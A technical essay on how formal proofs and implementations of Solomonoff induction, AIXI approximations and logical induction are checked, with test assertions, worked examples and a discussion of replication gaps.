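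Lean now also comes with a checker called con-leche, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. An AI model wrote it under close human supervision and proved that the theorems con-leche accepts can't contradict one another, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. The checker still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, so the team also made a version in Rust. In November 2026 mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

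For a proof about a toy predictor, a kernel bug is a remote worry. A wrong definition is much more likely.

### Checking that the statement is the intended one

Machine-checked proofs used to take too much work for most software. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the engineers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. AI models now write many such proofs, and Langley points out that once a statement is correct, the form of its proof hardly matters. The human work therefore shifts to making sure the statement is correct.

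In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena Project counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that Lean had checked the paper's main theorem.

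Even when the right theorem is there, reading it can take a long time. Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result about the building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them AI-written. Xena Project argues that the existence of the proof is the best evidence that these definitions are right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. This argument doesn't apply to mistakes that make a theorem trivial, such as Li's safety constraint.

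AI can also compare a theorem with its description in ordinary language. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026), a paper written mostly by AI, describes an archive of 211 Lean projects in which a language model does this for each theorem. The model has found mismatches, but nobody has independently measured how many it misses. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, reports that six kernels accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, yet 13 statements on its pages claimed more than the files proved.

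Even if the formal statement matches the theorem, the printed proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, does not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. If so, a tester who takes lemmas from the paper may be relying on steps that Lean never checked.

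Someone who wants to verify a toy implementation can test the specification in much the same way as code:

- Ask Lean which axioms the theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard ones, and anything else calls for an explanation.
- Prove a case with a known answer. The two-coin mixture should give the string 00 a probability of exactly 5/16.
- Prove that an interesting example satisfies the assumptions. An attempt to do this for a person who prefers Paris to the village would have exposed the fault in Li's axioms.
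- Prove that a faulty program violates the specification. A predictor that always answers 1/2 should fail dominance on the string 00.

One can also write the definition in two ways and prove them equivalent. Vajjha and colleagues define an agent's long-term reward as a sum of expected rewards, one for each step. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz start from the probabilities of entire infinite histories, which is closer to the textbook but harder to work with, and prove that this gives the same value as the sum. A mistake would then go unnoticed only if it affected both definitions in the same way.

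The same methods work for ideals that nobody can run. To check that a formal definition of AIXI's value is the recursive one, a researcher can apply it to Leike and Hutter's two-action environment and prove that it gives α a higher value than β. The proof involves only that simple environment, so it doesn't require calculating with the uncomputable mixture.

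## How have implementations of Solomonoff induction and AIXI been checked?

The Lean proofs about Solomonoff induction don't cover any runnable program. Researchers have mostly judged programs based on Solomonoff induction and AIXI by their scores in small games or on generated sequences, although several theorems about these programs would allow stricter checks.

### From AIXI to MC-AIXI

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) describes MC-AIXI-CTW, usually shortened to MC-AIXI. The agent follows AIXI's decision rule but replaces each part that would take too much computation.

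AIXI receives a percept, meaning an observation and a reward, after each action. If it plans two steps ahead, it chooses the first action a₁ that achieves

max over a₁, sum over x₁, max over a₂, sum over x₂, of (r₁ + r₂) × W.

x₁ and x₂ are the possible percepts, and r₁ and r₂ are their rewards. W is the sum of 2^−length over all programs that reproduce the agent's whole past and would output x₁ and x₂ in response to a₁ and a₂. Longer horizons add more pairs of max and sum.

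| In AIXI | In MC-AIXI | Guarantee lost | Weaker guarantee that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | Suffix trees of limited depth | A constant error bound in every computable environment | A slowly growing error bound in environments with a short memory |
| Exact planning | Monte Carlo tree search | The best action at every step | Estimates that converge as simulations increase |
| Planning to the end of the agent's life | Planning a few steps ahead, with some random actions | Average reward that approaches the best possible | Accurate values for any fixed policy over the short horizon |

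MC-AIXI predicts each bit of the next percept with context tree weighting. The error bound still holds, but only if the environment follows a fixed rule that depends on a limited number of recent steps and the trees are deep enough to cover those steps. The bound also grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the program has to estimate the probability of a 1 in each context. If each percept is one flip of the same biased coin, regardless of the agent's actions, the total expected squared error is at most about 7 over a thousand steps and 12 over a million. A test can check the program against these limits.

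The search simulates possible futures and stores the average reward after each action. Its estimates converge to the exact values if one constant is set suitably, but the theorem doesn't give the number of simulations needed.

The guarantee about average reward applies least well to MC-AIXI, and no theorem in Veness and colleagues' paper covers the program's long-term reward. They prove the guarantee for an agent that plans exactly to the end of its life, in a countable class of environments where it can always recover from a mistake. But MC-AIXI's mixture covers every coin bias between 0 and 1, which is an uncountable class. They acknowledge that their argument "isn't completely rigorous" for this reason, and suggest that a mixture over a fine grid of biases would behave similarly. They also explain that planning to the end of life is infeasible, so the program uses a short horizon and sometimes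 acts at random.

### Turning the theorems into checks

The learning part can be tested without planning. After each action, the probabilities of the possible percepts must add up to one. Changing an action must not change the probability of earlier percepts. A program that mistakenly treats the agent's own actions as data when updating its coin estimates would probably fail one of these tests.

Another invariant is that planning should leave the learned model unchanged. When MC-AIXI simulates a future, it updates its trees with imagined percepts, then reverses the updates. A tester can record the trees' counts before a search and compare them afterwards. If any count has changed, the agent is learning from imagined percepts.

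#### Exact planning in a tiny world

With two actions, two percepts and a horizon of three steps, there are (2 × 2)³ = 64 possible histories. A program can enumerate them all and apply the max and sum operations exactly, providing a reference to check the search against. Giving both programs the true environment instead of a learned model separates planning errors from learning errors.

Suppose the actions are "take" and "wait", and each percept is a reward of 0 or 1. If the agent takes first, it gets a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards. If it waits first, it gets nothing for that wait, but it gets a reward of 1 for each further wait until it takes, after which it gets nothing more.

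| Planner | Value of taking first | Value of waiting first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 1 | 2 | Wait |
| Tree search, as simulations increase | 1 | Approaches 2 | Wait |
| Random simulations without a tree | 1 | 0.75 | Take |
| Exact enumeration, horizon one step too short | 1 | 1 | Tie |

The third planner models the agent as acting at random after its first action. It therefore gives the second wait a probability of 0.5 and the third a probability of 0.25, for a total of 0.75. Running more simulations doesn't correct this error.

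A correct tree search can also take a very long time to find the answer. Its rule for choosing which action to simulate next adds a bonus, scaled by a constant C, for rarely tried actions. The first simulation of waiting returns 0 half the time. When it does, a search with C set to √2, a common setting, tries waiting again after two simulations of taking. With C set to 0.1, it doesn't try waiting again until it has run more than 70,000 simulations. The estimates converge in both cases, so a tester should compare them at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 simulations and record C.

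This example is deterministic, so it doesn't test how the planner averages over percepts. A generator can produce better test cases by drawing the 42 probabilities that define a random environment of this size and including some exact ties between actions.

The tester also has to be careful with the paper's notation. In the opening formula, a horizon of m covers m + 1 actions, but in the later definition of value it covers m. With m = 3, there are 256 histories under the first convention and 64 under the second. In the proof about values, the ratio in the definition of KL divergence is also inverted, which would make the divergence negative, but the following steps use the correct ratio.

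#### A bound that is too loose for short tests

The surviving theorem about values bounds the total squared difference between a policy's true value and its value under the learned model. The bound has explicit constants but grows with the cube of the horizon. For a one-bit percept from a single coin and a horizon of three steps, even a program whose values are as wrong as possible needs at least about 28 steps to exceed it. With a horizon of ten, it needs about 115. Longer runs can reveal a violation, but comparing the values directly with an exact calculation is far more sensitive.

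### What the original experiments tested

Veness and colleagues ran MC-AIXI on eight small problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses and a simplified form of poker, and on a harder version of Pac-Man. They measured average reward over 5,000 steps after a learning period. The agent matched or beat two other algorithms on all eight problems, and its reward approached the optimum with enough experience and simulations. The most demanding problem took 25,000 simulations and 12.6 seconds per decision.

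These results show that the combined program can learn and plan. The experiments didn't compare its probabilities with the error bound or its search with exact planning. The researchers did check their own version of Active-LZ, one of the rival algorithms, by reproducing its published results.

Veness and colleagues also replaced the tree search with random simulations (the third planner in the table above). On six of the eight problems, the average reward changed by at most 0.03. On the other two, it fell from 0.25 to 0.20 in rock-paper-scissors, and from 3.97 to −0.97 in a problem where the agent has to listen for a tiger, stand up and then open the right door. A bug that disabled the tree would therefore have been hard to detect from the scores on most of the problems. Veness and colleagues suggest that, on these problems, learning an accurate model matters more than planning several steps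 ahead.

The scores are also weak evidence of how AIXI itself would explore. In the original tiger problem, the program still chose a random action about 60 per cent of the time after 5,000 learning steps. AIXI has no rule for choosing random actions and explores only when its calculation of expected reward favours exploring.

### AIXIjs: theoretical agents in small mazes

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared several relatives of AIXI using AIXIjs, an open-source program that runs in a web browser. In most experiments, an agent explored a ten-by-ten maze with one hidden dispenser that gave 100 points three-quarters of the time. The agent lost 1 point for moving over an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall. The agents planned six steps ahead with 600 simulations per decision, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

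Some of the agents' behaviour matched the theory. Knowledge-seeking agents receive an internal reward for learning instead of points. Two of them value percepts to which their model assigns low probability, and theory predicts that a source of random noise can trap such agents. In a maze where the agents knew everything except the dispenser's location, these two stayed at the dispenser once they found it, because it gave out points at random and so remained unpredictable. A third agent values only information that changes its beliefs. It kept exploring and did much better than the other two when the agents also had to learn the maze's layout. The AIXI-style agent sometimes settled for a poor dispenser without finding a better one, which fits the theoretical result that AIXI may explore too little.

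In the mazes, Thompson sampling usually earned less than the AIXI-style agent, even though it has a theoretical guarantee that AIXI lacks. Thompson sampling picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by current belief, acts on it for a while and then picks again. It is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes it as a remedy for AIXI's failures.

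Aslanides and colleagues give two explanations. First, the best plan under each hypothesis is to go to one tile and wait there, which is a slow way to search a maze. Second, the planner calculates only six steps ahead, so a tile farther away than that adds nothing to the value of a plan. The theorem assumes a much longer horizon. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, the first six steps carry only about 6 per cent of the total weight, and covering 95 per cent would take 299 steps. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, which also sets no deadline.

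The gap narrowed when the agents planned ten steps ahead with 100 milliseconds per decision. This supports the explanations but doesn't distinguish between them, because both the horizon and the computing budget changed. Thompson sampling also benefits from a time limit, since it simulates one hypothesis instead of a whole mixture. A better test would change only the horizon, in a maze small enough for exact planning.

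In another surprise, the AIXI-style agent did worse when the dispenser always gave a reward than when it gave one three times in four. Aslanides and colleagues suggest that a reliable dispenser lets the agent rule out nearby tiles quickly, and the remaining possible locations may all be beyond its planning range.

In mazes with a reliable dispenser, an agent that prefers the simplest hypothesis outperformed the AIXI-style agent with equal prior weights. But all the hypotheses had equally long descriptions, so the program used each one's position in a list as its complexity. The list began near the agent's starting point, which favoured nearby dispensers. A list that began at the opposite corner would have favoured distant ones.

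### A replication that did not match

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2013) tested MC-AIXI on a much wider range of problems. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) test generates random programs in a small programming language and uses each one as an environment. Shorter programs are more likely, as in Solomonoff's prior. An agent's score is its average reward over the sampled environments, and an agent that acts at random scores 0. In the longest runs, of 100,000 steps, MC-AIXI scored highest.

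The slides *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) report a replication with newly generated programs. The table shows the new score minus the original, using the best result found for each agent at each length. Freq chooses the action with the highest average reward so far, except for occasional random choices. The next three agents are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action.

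| Steps | Freq | Q(0) | Q(λ) | HLQ(λ) | MC-AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.1 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.5 ± 0.6 | 3.5 ± 1.8 |
| 3,000 | 0.2 ± 0.6 | −0.2 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.7 | 2.5 ± 1.6 |
| 10,000 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −0.1 ± 1.9 |
| 30,000 | −0.4 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 0.7 | −1.4 ± 0.7 | −1.4 ± 0.7 | −1.6 ± 1.7 |
| 100,000 | −1.0 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 0.7 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

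The simple agents' scores were close to the originals, and the ranking of the agents by their best scores stayed the same. Half of the simple agents' scores differed from the originals by more than their margins, and all of those were lower, possibly because the new programs were slightly harder. If MC-AIXI faced the same programs, their difficulty might explain about one point of its 4.3-point shortfall in the longest runs.

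Vadinský's explanation for the difference in MC-AIXI's scores is that its original settings are unknown. Settings mattered a great deal across the 840 combinations Vadinský tried. In the longest runs, combinations that planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8, while the others averaged 49.5. Among those that planned further ahead, gradually reducing random exploration raised the average from 42.5 to 50.6. But the table already uses the best combination, so settings can explain the shortfall only if the original ones lie outside the range Vadinský tried. Choosing the highest of hundreds of noisy scores also tends to inflate the result, which may account for some of the gain in short runs but makes the shortfall in long runs harder to explain. Vadinský does not attribute the difference to a bug.

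The two studies also disagree about the effect of changing the number of symbols in the programming language, which sets how many actions an agent can choose from. Legg and Veness tried 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5 and found "qualitatively the same" results, although every agent learned more slowly with more symbols. In the replication, average scores with 20 symbols differed significantly from those with fewer, and the ranking of the agents changed. Scores fell as the number of actions grew for every agent except Freq, and MC-AIXI was especially affected. Slower learning would be enough to lower scores in runs of fixed length, so the studies conflict only over the ranking. Vadinský suspects that the agents' settings were too closely tuned to five symbols. Repeating the search for good settings with 20 symbols would test this. Changing the number of observations made no significant difference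 to average scores, as in the original.

Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, reached the same overall findings and judged the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient test generally reliable but sensitive to its settings. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, applied the test to agents based on neural networks.

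*Even better Open-source AIT Software* (2026), by a developer named Noah, reports a newer comparison of three implementations of MC-AIXI. The new version earned less reward than both older ones in 6 of 18 trials, more than both in 5, and an amount in between in 7. If the programs were equally good, each outcome would occur about six times, so the results show no clear difference, though 18 trials could reveal only a large one. The programs predict using context tree weighting, which is an exact calculation, so a stricter test would give all three the same history and settings and check that their probabilities match, apart from rounding.

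### Neural networks as approximations of Solomonoff induction

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the output of random programs, instead of averaging over the programs directly. They prove that training on this data leads to Solomonoff's predictions in the limit, provided that the network can represent them and training finds them. In the experiments, each program was limited to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols, so the networks were learning a computable, truncated version of Solomonoff's prior.

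The most precise comparison used data generated from randomly chosen suffix trees. Context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions for such data, so the researchers could measure how far each network fell short. On 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, the largest Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, matched context tree weighting. The largest LSTM, an older type of network, came close. But on sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed while the LSTMs still did well. Context tree weighting's guarantee holds at any length, so a network that matches it at one length may not have learned the same rule.

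Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for data from random programs, so the researchers bounded the ideal predictor's loss using the program that generated each sequence, after removing some redundant instructions. Solomonoff's prior gives a sequence at least the weight of any program that prints it, so the ideal predictor's log loss in bits is at most the length of that program. All the networks had an average loss below this bound, although they were not given the programs.

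A loss below the limit can't show that a network is close to the ideal. Suppose a sequence has a known program of 60 bits, which sets the limit, but other programs also print the sequence and reduce the ideal's loss to 40 bits. A network with a loss of 55 bits is below the limit but still 15 bits worse than the ideal. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the limit as loose and say they can't guarantee that the networks are universal.

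A smaller experiment could measure the distance exactly. Their programming language has seven instructions, so there are only 137,256 programs of one to six instructions. A tester could run each one for up to a fixed number of steps, add up the programs' weights to get the exact truncated prior, and compare it with a network trained on samples from the same programs.

Even then, a small average error would not rule out large errors on rare programs, as in the rare-opening example. Li and Teng also analyse test data that differ from the training data. If no environment is more than C times as common in the test as in training, their error bound grows like log C + C × η, where η is the average excess loss in training. Ignoring constant factors, an excess of 0.01 bits therefore adds about 0.01 to the bound if the mix stays the same and about 1 if C is 100. If a network trained on a finite sample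 gives zero probability to a symbol that has positive probability under the ideal, its expected excess loss is infinite, although an ordinary test set may never contain that symbol.

### Which AIXI is the standard?

Solomonoff's prior depends on a universal machine, roughly the programming language used to measure program length. The choice of machine has a limited effect on prediction. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that for any sequence generated by a deterministic program, changing the machine changes the upper limit on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. The constant can be large, but it doesn't grow with the length of the sequence.

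A bad prior, such as the dogmatic prior, can keep AIXI from ever collecting the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter apply the same argument to the measure of intelligence that the AIQ test approximates. If AIXI and the measure are defined with different universal Turing machines, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

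Legg and Veness had already called the choice of machine perhaps the "most worrying potential problem" with the measure. They expected AIXI to do well on any machine if it could first train on sample environments, and they found similar results after small changes to their own language. Leike and Hutter's proof uses much more extreme machines, so both findings can be true. An AIQ score is relative to a particular language, and a low score doesn't show that a program implements AIXI incorrectly.

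In MC-AIXI, the prior also depends on how the programmer encodes percepts as bits. A pattern that needs a small suffix tree under one encoding may need a large one under another, so two correct implementations can make different predictions from the same experience. Anyone comparing them has to give both the same encoding, bit order and tree depth before treating a disagreement as an error.

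## What can be checked in an implementation of logical induction?

Logical induction is better suited to checking than MC-AIXI because its main theorem is about a computable algorithm. No finite test can refute that theorem, but its proof divides the algorithm into four parts. Each part has properties that hold on every day, and a tester can check them on small problems.

### The criterion

Each day, a logical inductor sets prices for shares that pay $1 if a sentence is true. A separate program, the deductive process, outputs proved sentences day by day. Traders are programs that choose how many shares to buy or sell at each day's prices.

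Some sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world labels each sentence true or false, following the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and labelling true every sentence the deductive process has output so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the logical induction criterion if it is not exploited by any trader whose strategy for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n.

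Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process outputs the sentence on day 10, the trader's largest plausible loss is $4.50, on day 9. From day 10 its profit grows by 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market.

No finite price history can violate the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market satisfies it. You could set every price to 0 on day 23 of a logical inductor, and the result would still be a logical inductor. Suppose a trader exploits the altered market. A copy of that trader with the altered prices stored in its code could make the same later trades against the original market. Because the prices differ on only finitely many days, the copy's total profit would differ by only a limited amount, so it would exploit the original market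 too.

A logical inductor could continue from any prices a program has produced so far, and the whole sequence would satisfy the logical induction criterion.

### Four parts and their daily limits

#### The list of traders

The list pairs every possible program with every polynomial that has whole-number coefficients. On day n, entry k runs its program for at most f(n) steps, where f is its polynomial. If the program outputs a valid strategy in time, the entry uses it, and otherwise it makes no trade. Every polynomial-time trader therefore appears somewhere on the list. Entry k joins the market on day k, which gives two assertions:

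```python
assert steps_used[k] <= f[k](n)
if n < k:
    assert trade[k] == 0
```

A valid strategy is a formula that turns prices into a number of shares. The formula may use fractions, present and past prices, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and 1/max(1, x). These operations ensure that the number of shares changes continuously with the prices. Ordinary division would allow sudden jumps. For example, a trader that buys 1/(½ − p) shares at price p switches from huge purchases to huge sales as p passes ½, and its possible gain is at least $2 at every price other than ½. A generator of test traders should build formulas only from the permitted operations.

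No assertion can show that the list of traders is complete, and in a toy implementation it won't be. If a market is built from ten traders, the guarantee against exploitation covers only those ten.

#### The budgeter

If the algorithm added all the traders together, the losses of a bad trader could cancel the profits of a good one. The budgeter prevents this by limiting how much each trader can lose. The holdings of a trader with a budget of b dollars are never worth less than −b dollars in any plausible world.

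Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 buys one share of a sentence each day at 40 cents, and the sentence might be false. After two days the trader could have lost 80 cents. A third share could lose another 40 cents, but only 20 cents of the budget remain, so the budgeter cuts the purchase to half a share. The trader's original plan would by then have lost $1.20 in one plausible world, so the budgeter blocks all its later trades, even if the deductive process proves the sentence the next day.

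A budgeter that blocked every trade would also keep losses within the limit. The tester therefore also needs to assert another part of the same lemma, which says that the budgeter leaves a trader's trades unchanged if they never put b dollars at risk.

```python
for w in plausible_worlds(n):
    assert value(budgeted[k, b], w) >= -b
if lowest_value_so_far(original[k]) > -b:
    assert budgeted_trade[k, b] == original_trade[k]
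```

The second assertion catches a bug that the first would miss. Suppose the programmer loops over all assignments of true and false instead of only the plausible ones. The budgeter then shuts down a trader that keeps buying an already proved sentence for less than $1, although this trader can't lose money. The proof of the main theorem depends on such traders staying active.

#### The trading firm

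The firm adds up the traders on the list, each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Trader k with budget b has a weight of 2^−(k+b). In every plausible world, the firm's holdings are worth at least 2^−(k+b) times those of any one budgeted trader, minus 2:

```python
for w in plausible_worlds(n):
    assert value(firm, w) >= value(budgeted[k, b], w) / 2**(k + b) - 2
```

The budgeted traders can lose at most 2 in total. Each loses at most b before being weighted by 2^−(k+b), and the sum of b × 2^−(k+b) over all positive integers k and b is 2.

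A faulty implementation can satisfy this inequality for a long time. For example, a firm that never traded would pass until the first trader, with a budget of $1, had gained more than $8. Checking the firm's trade directly is more sensitive. If only the first trader is active and it stays within every budget, its weights add up to ½, so the firm should buy exactly half as many shares as the trader would.

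The sum over budgets is infinite, but it can be computed in finitely many steps. The budgeter changes nothing above some computable budget, so Garrabrant and colleagues combine all the larger budgets into one term. A programmer might instead drop budgets above, say, $3. The trader who buys "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents each day would then have to stop after six days, four days before the proof arrives. With a budget of $5, the same trader is never restricted.

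#### The market maker

The market maker receives the firm's formula and looks for prices at which the firm can hardly profit. On day n, the firm's trade may gain at most 2^−n in any world. The worlds here include every assignment of true and false, even inconsistent ones, which makes the check short. The tester can find the worst case for each sentence separately and add up the results:

```python
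worst = sum(max(q * (1 - p), -q * p) for q, p in firm_trade)
assert worst <= Fraction(1, 2**n)
```

Here q is the number of shares the firm buys at price p, and a negative q means that it sells.

The main theorem follows from these limits. If a trader on the list made unlimited profits at limited risk, so would the firm, but the market maker keeps the firm's total gain below $1. The same limits give an explicit bound that the theorem doesn't state. Once trader k has joined, its gains under a budget of b dollars stay below 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars in every plausible world. The bound is $12 for the first trader with a budget of $1, and $98,304 for the tenth with a budget of $5. A finite run can refute this bound, but the bound is far too loose to be useful for most of the list.

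### A market with one sentence

Suppose there is one sentence and one trader, who deals directly with the market maker and buys 1 − 2p shares of the sentence at price p. The right price is ½, because the trader then buys nothing and nobody profits.

The proof that suitable prices exist uses a function that adds the number of shares the trader buys to the price, or subtracts the number it sells, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous function of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. Here the trader buys 1 − 2p shares at price p, so the function turns p into p + (1 − 2p) = 1 − p, which leaves only ½ unchanged.

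The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that point. Applying the function repeatedly, starting from 0.4, gives 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.6, without ever settling. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use a brute-force search through all possible fractions.

If the faulty program stops at 0.4, the market maker sells the trader 0.2 shares at 40 cents each. The trader gains 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if the sentence is true and loses 0.08 if it is false. The table assumes that the program makes the same mistake every day.

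| Day | Permitted gain | Actual gain if true | Total permitted | Total actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.875 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.12 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.0020 | 0.12 | 0.998 | 1.08 |

The daily check misses the fault on day 3 and catches it on day 4. A tester who checked only the total would not find it until day 9.

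The fault would take slightly longer to show in the full algorithm. If this trader is first on the list and nobody else trades, the firm buys only half as many shares, so its gain is 0.06 and the check fails on day 5. If the trader is tenth on the list, the check fails on day 14. A three-day test would miss the fault in every case.

A failed check shows that the program isn't running the paper's algorithm, but its prices may still satisfy the criterion. If the deductive process never settles the sentence, a constant price of 0.4 satisfies the criterion in this small market. Someone who holds h shares bought at that price has gained 0.6h in one plausible world and lost 0.4h in the other, so nobody can have unlimited gains without also risking unlimited losses. If the deductive process proves the sentence, the same constant price lets the trader exploit the market.

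Floating-point rounding also eventually makes the check fail. If a trader buys 1 − 3p shares at price p, the right price is 1/3, which ordinary floating-point numbers can't represent exactly. At either of the two nearest numbers, the trader could gain about two-thirds of 2^−54. From day 55, that is more than the check allows, so no ordinary floating-point price passes, whereas an exact fraction always does.

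### Flint's Python implementation

The only public implementation seems to be Alex Flint's Python package, which accompanies a guide to logical induction for software engineers. According to the package's documentation, Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python*, the code puts simplicity before efficiency. Its main function, `update`, takes one observation and one trading algorithm and returns a list of sentences with their prices. Separate files handle sentences, trading formulas, price histories and possible worlds, so a tester can check these parts one at a time.

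The user replaces the deductive process with observations, and the list of all polynomial-time traders with supplied trading algorithms. The second replacement is sensible because an interesting trader might be at position one million in a list of all programs, where its weight would be below 2^−1,000,000.

The basic sentences in Flint's package are labels such as "the sky is blue", which the code can join with "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Garrabrant and colleagues also treat a statement such as "some number has property X" as an indivisible unit, so this does not weaken the algorithm. But their deductive process supplies the arithmetic, while in Flint's package "1 + 1 = 2" has no more meaning than "the sky is blue" until the user enters observations that connect it to other sentences.

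Monastic Academy gives an example with two updates:

| Sentence | Price after update 1 | Price after update 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The sky is blue | 1 | 0 |
| The sky is blue or the sky is green | 0 | 1 |

The first set of prices is incoherent, because "blue or green" can't be less likely than "blue". The criterion permits such prices on any finite number of days, so they aren't evidence of a bug. The algorithm can easily produce them. If a trader buys "blue" whatever the price and nobody trades "blue or green", the market maker has to charge about $1 for "blue", and "blue or green" gets a price of 0. The printed example doesn't include the trades, so a reader can't tell whether the market maker kept within its limit. Recording the firm's trade next to the prices would let a tester check this.

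Two correct implementations can produce different prices if they search the fractions in a different order. In the one-sentence market, any price from about 0.19 to 0.81 passes on day 1, and any from about 0.44 to 0.56 on day 4. Differential testing still works for the budgeter and the firm, whose outputs are exact once the traders, observations and past prices are fixed.

### What the full algorithm costs

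Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for the running time, which they call "abysmal", because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. In the one-sentence market, for example, the price on day 10 has to be within about 2^−10 of ½. If ten sentences needed the same precision and the program tried every combination of prices in steps of 2^−10, it would have about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations to try. At a billion per second, that would take about 40 trillion years. Each extra day roughly doubles the number of prices to try for each sentence.

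The budgeter requires further computation because it has to find a trader's worst loss over all plausible worlds. With 20 unrelated sentences, there are already about a million such worlds. The firm repeats this search for every trader and many budgets.

A toy implementation can avoid much of the search. Checking a proposed set of prices takes one pass over the sentences, however the program found them. The implementation could therefore use a fast, unverified solver to propose prices and could check them with a few lines of exact arithmetic, as in the verified solvers for Markov decision processes. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a similar approach for practical use, with a limited subject, a collection of very fast traders and approximate methods such as gradient descent. They say it is an open empirical question whether this would learn logical patterns well.

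### Properties that no feasible run can confirm

Much of the interest in logical induction comes from the properties that Garrabrant and colleagues prove for every market that satisfies the criterion. These properties are asymptotic. For example, if an efficient program generates a sequence of theorems, a logical inductor learns to give the nth theorem a price near $1 by day n, often long before the deductive process proves it. But this holds only from some day onwards, and the theorem sets no limit on how late that day can be.

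Calibration is similar. Roughly, suppose the price is near 80 cents infinitely often on a suitable sequence of sentences. If the share of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents settles down, it settles near 80 per cent. If the share never settles, it only has to come close to 80 per cent infinitely often.

A correct program can look badly miscalibrated on the sentences checked so far. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a block are equivalent, and their truth depends on whether some very distant digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give each sentence a probability of 50 per cent. After four blocks, the last block makes up 90 per cent of the 1,111 sentences, so a calibration chart would show that either at least 90 per cent or at most about 10 per cent of them were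 true. A program could also be rigged to get a perfect chart by giving 80 per cent to five sentences, four already known to be true and one known to be false.

Self-trust is even harder to check. Roughly, a logical inductor's probability for a sentence, conditional on its later giving that sentence a probability above 95 per cent, is at least 95 per cent, with an error that vanishes in the limit. To learn this, the program needs sentences about its own future prices, and the deductive process eventually has to prove what those prices were by working through the program's calculations. It can't do so if day 10 would take trillions of years to compute. In Flint's package, a sentence about tomorrow's price would be only a label, like any other sentence.

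A demonstration with a few chosen traders can appear to show one of these properties. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the nth sentence in a sequence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents, a logical inductor's prices for those sentences converge to 80 cents. A programmer could produce this price on the first day by supplying a trader that buys below 80 cents and sells above it. The run would show that the market maker responds correctly to that trader, but it would be no evidence that the program had learned how the paradox works, because the programmer put the answer into the trader.

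Chosen traders are still useful for tests, because the daily limits can turn a guarantee of eventual coherence into a bound for a specific day. One of the paper's example strategies compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, "it is not the case that the sentence is false". If the prices differ by d, the trader buys d shares of the cheaper one and sells d of the other. This trade never loses money in a plausible world, so no budget restricts it. Its largest gain over all assignments of true and false is d × (1 + d). If the trader is in position k and nobody else trades these two sentences, the market maker's limit forces d below 2^(k−n) on day n. If the trader is third, for example, the two prices must be less than a cent apart by day 10, and a program that leaves a wider gap has a bug.

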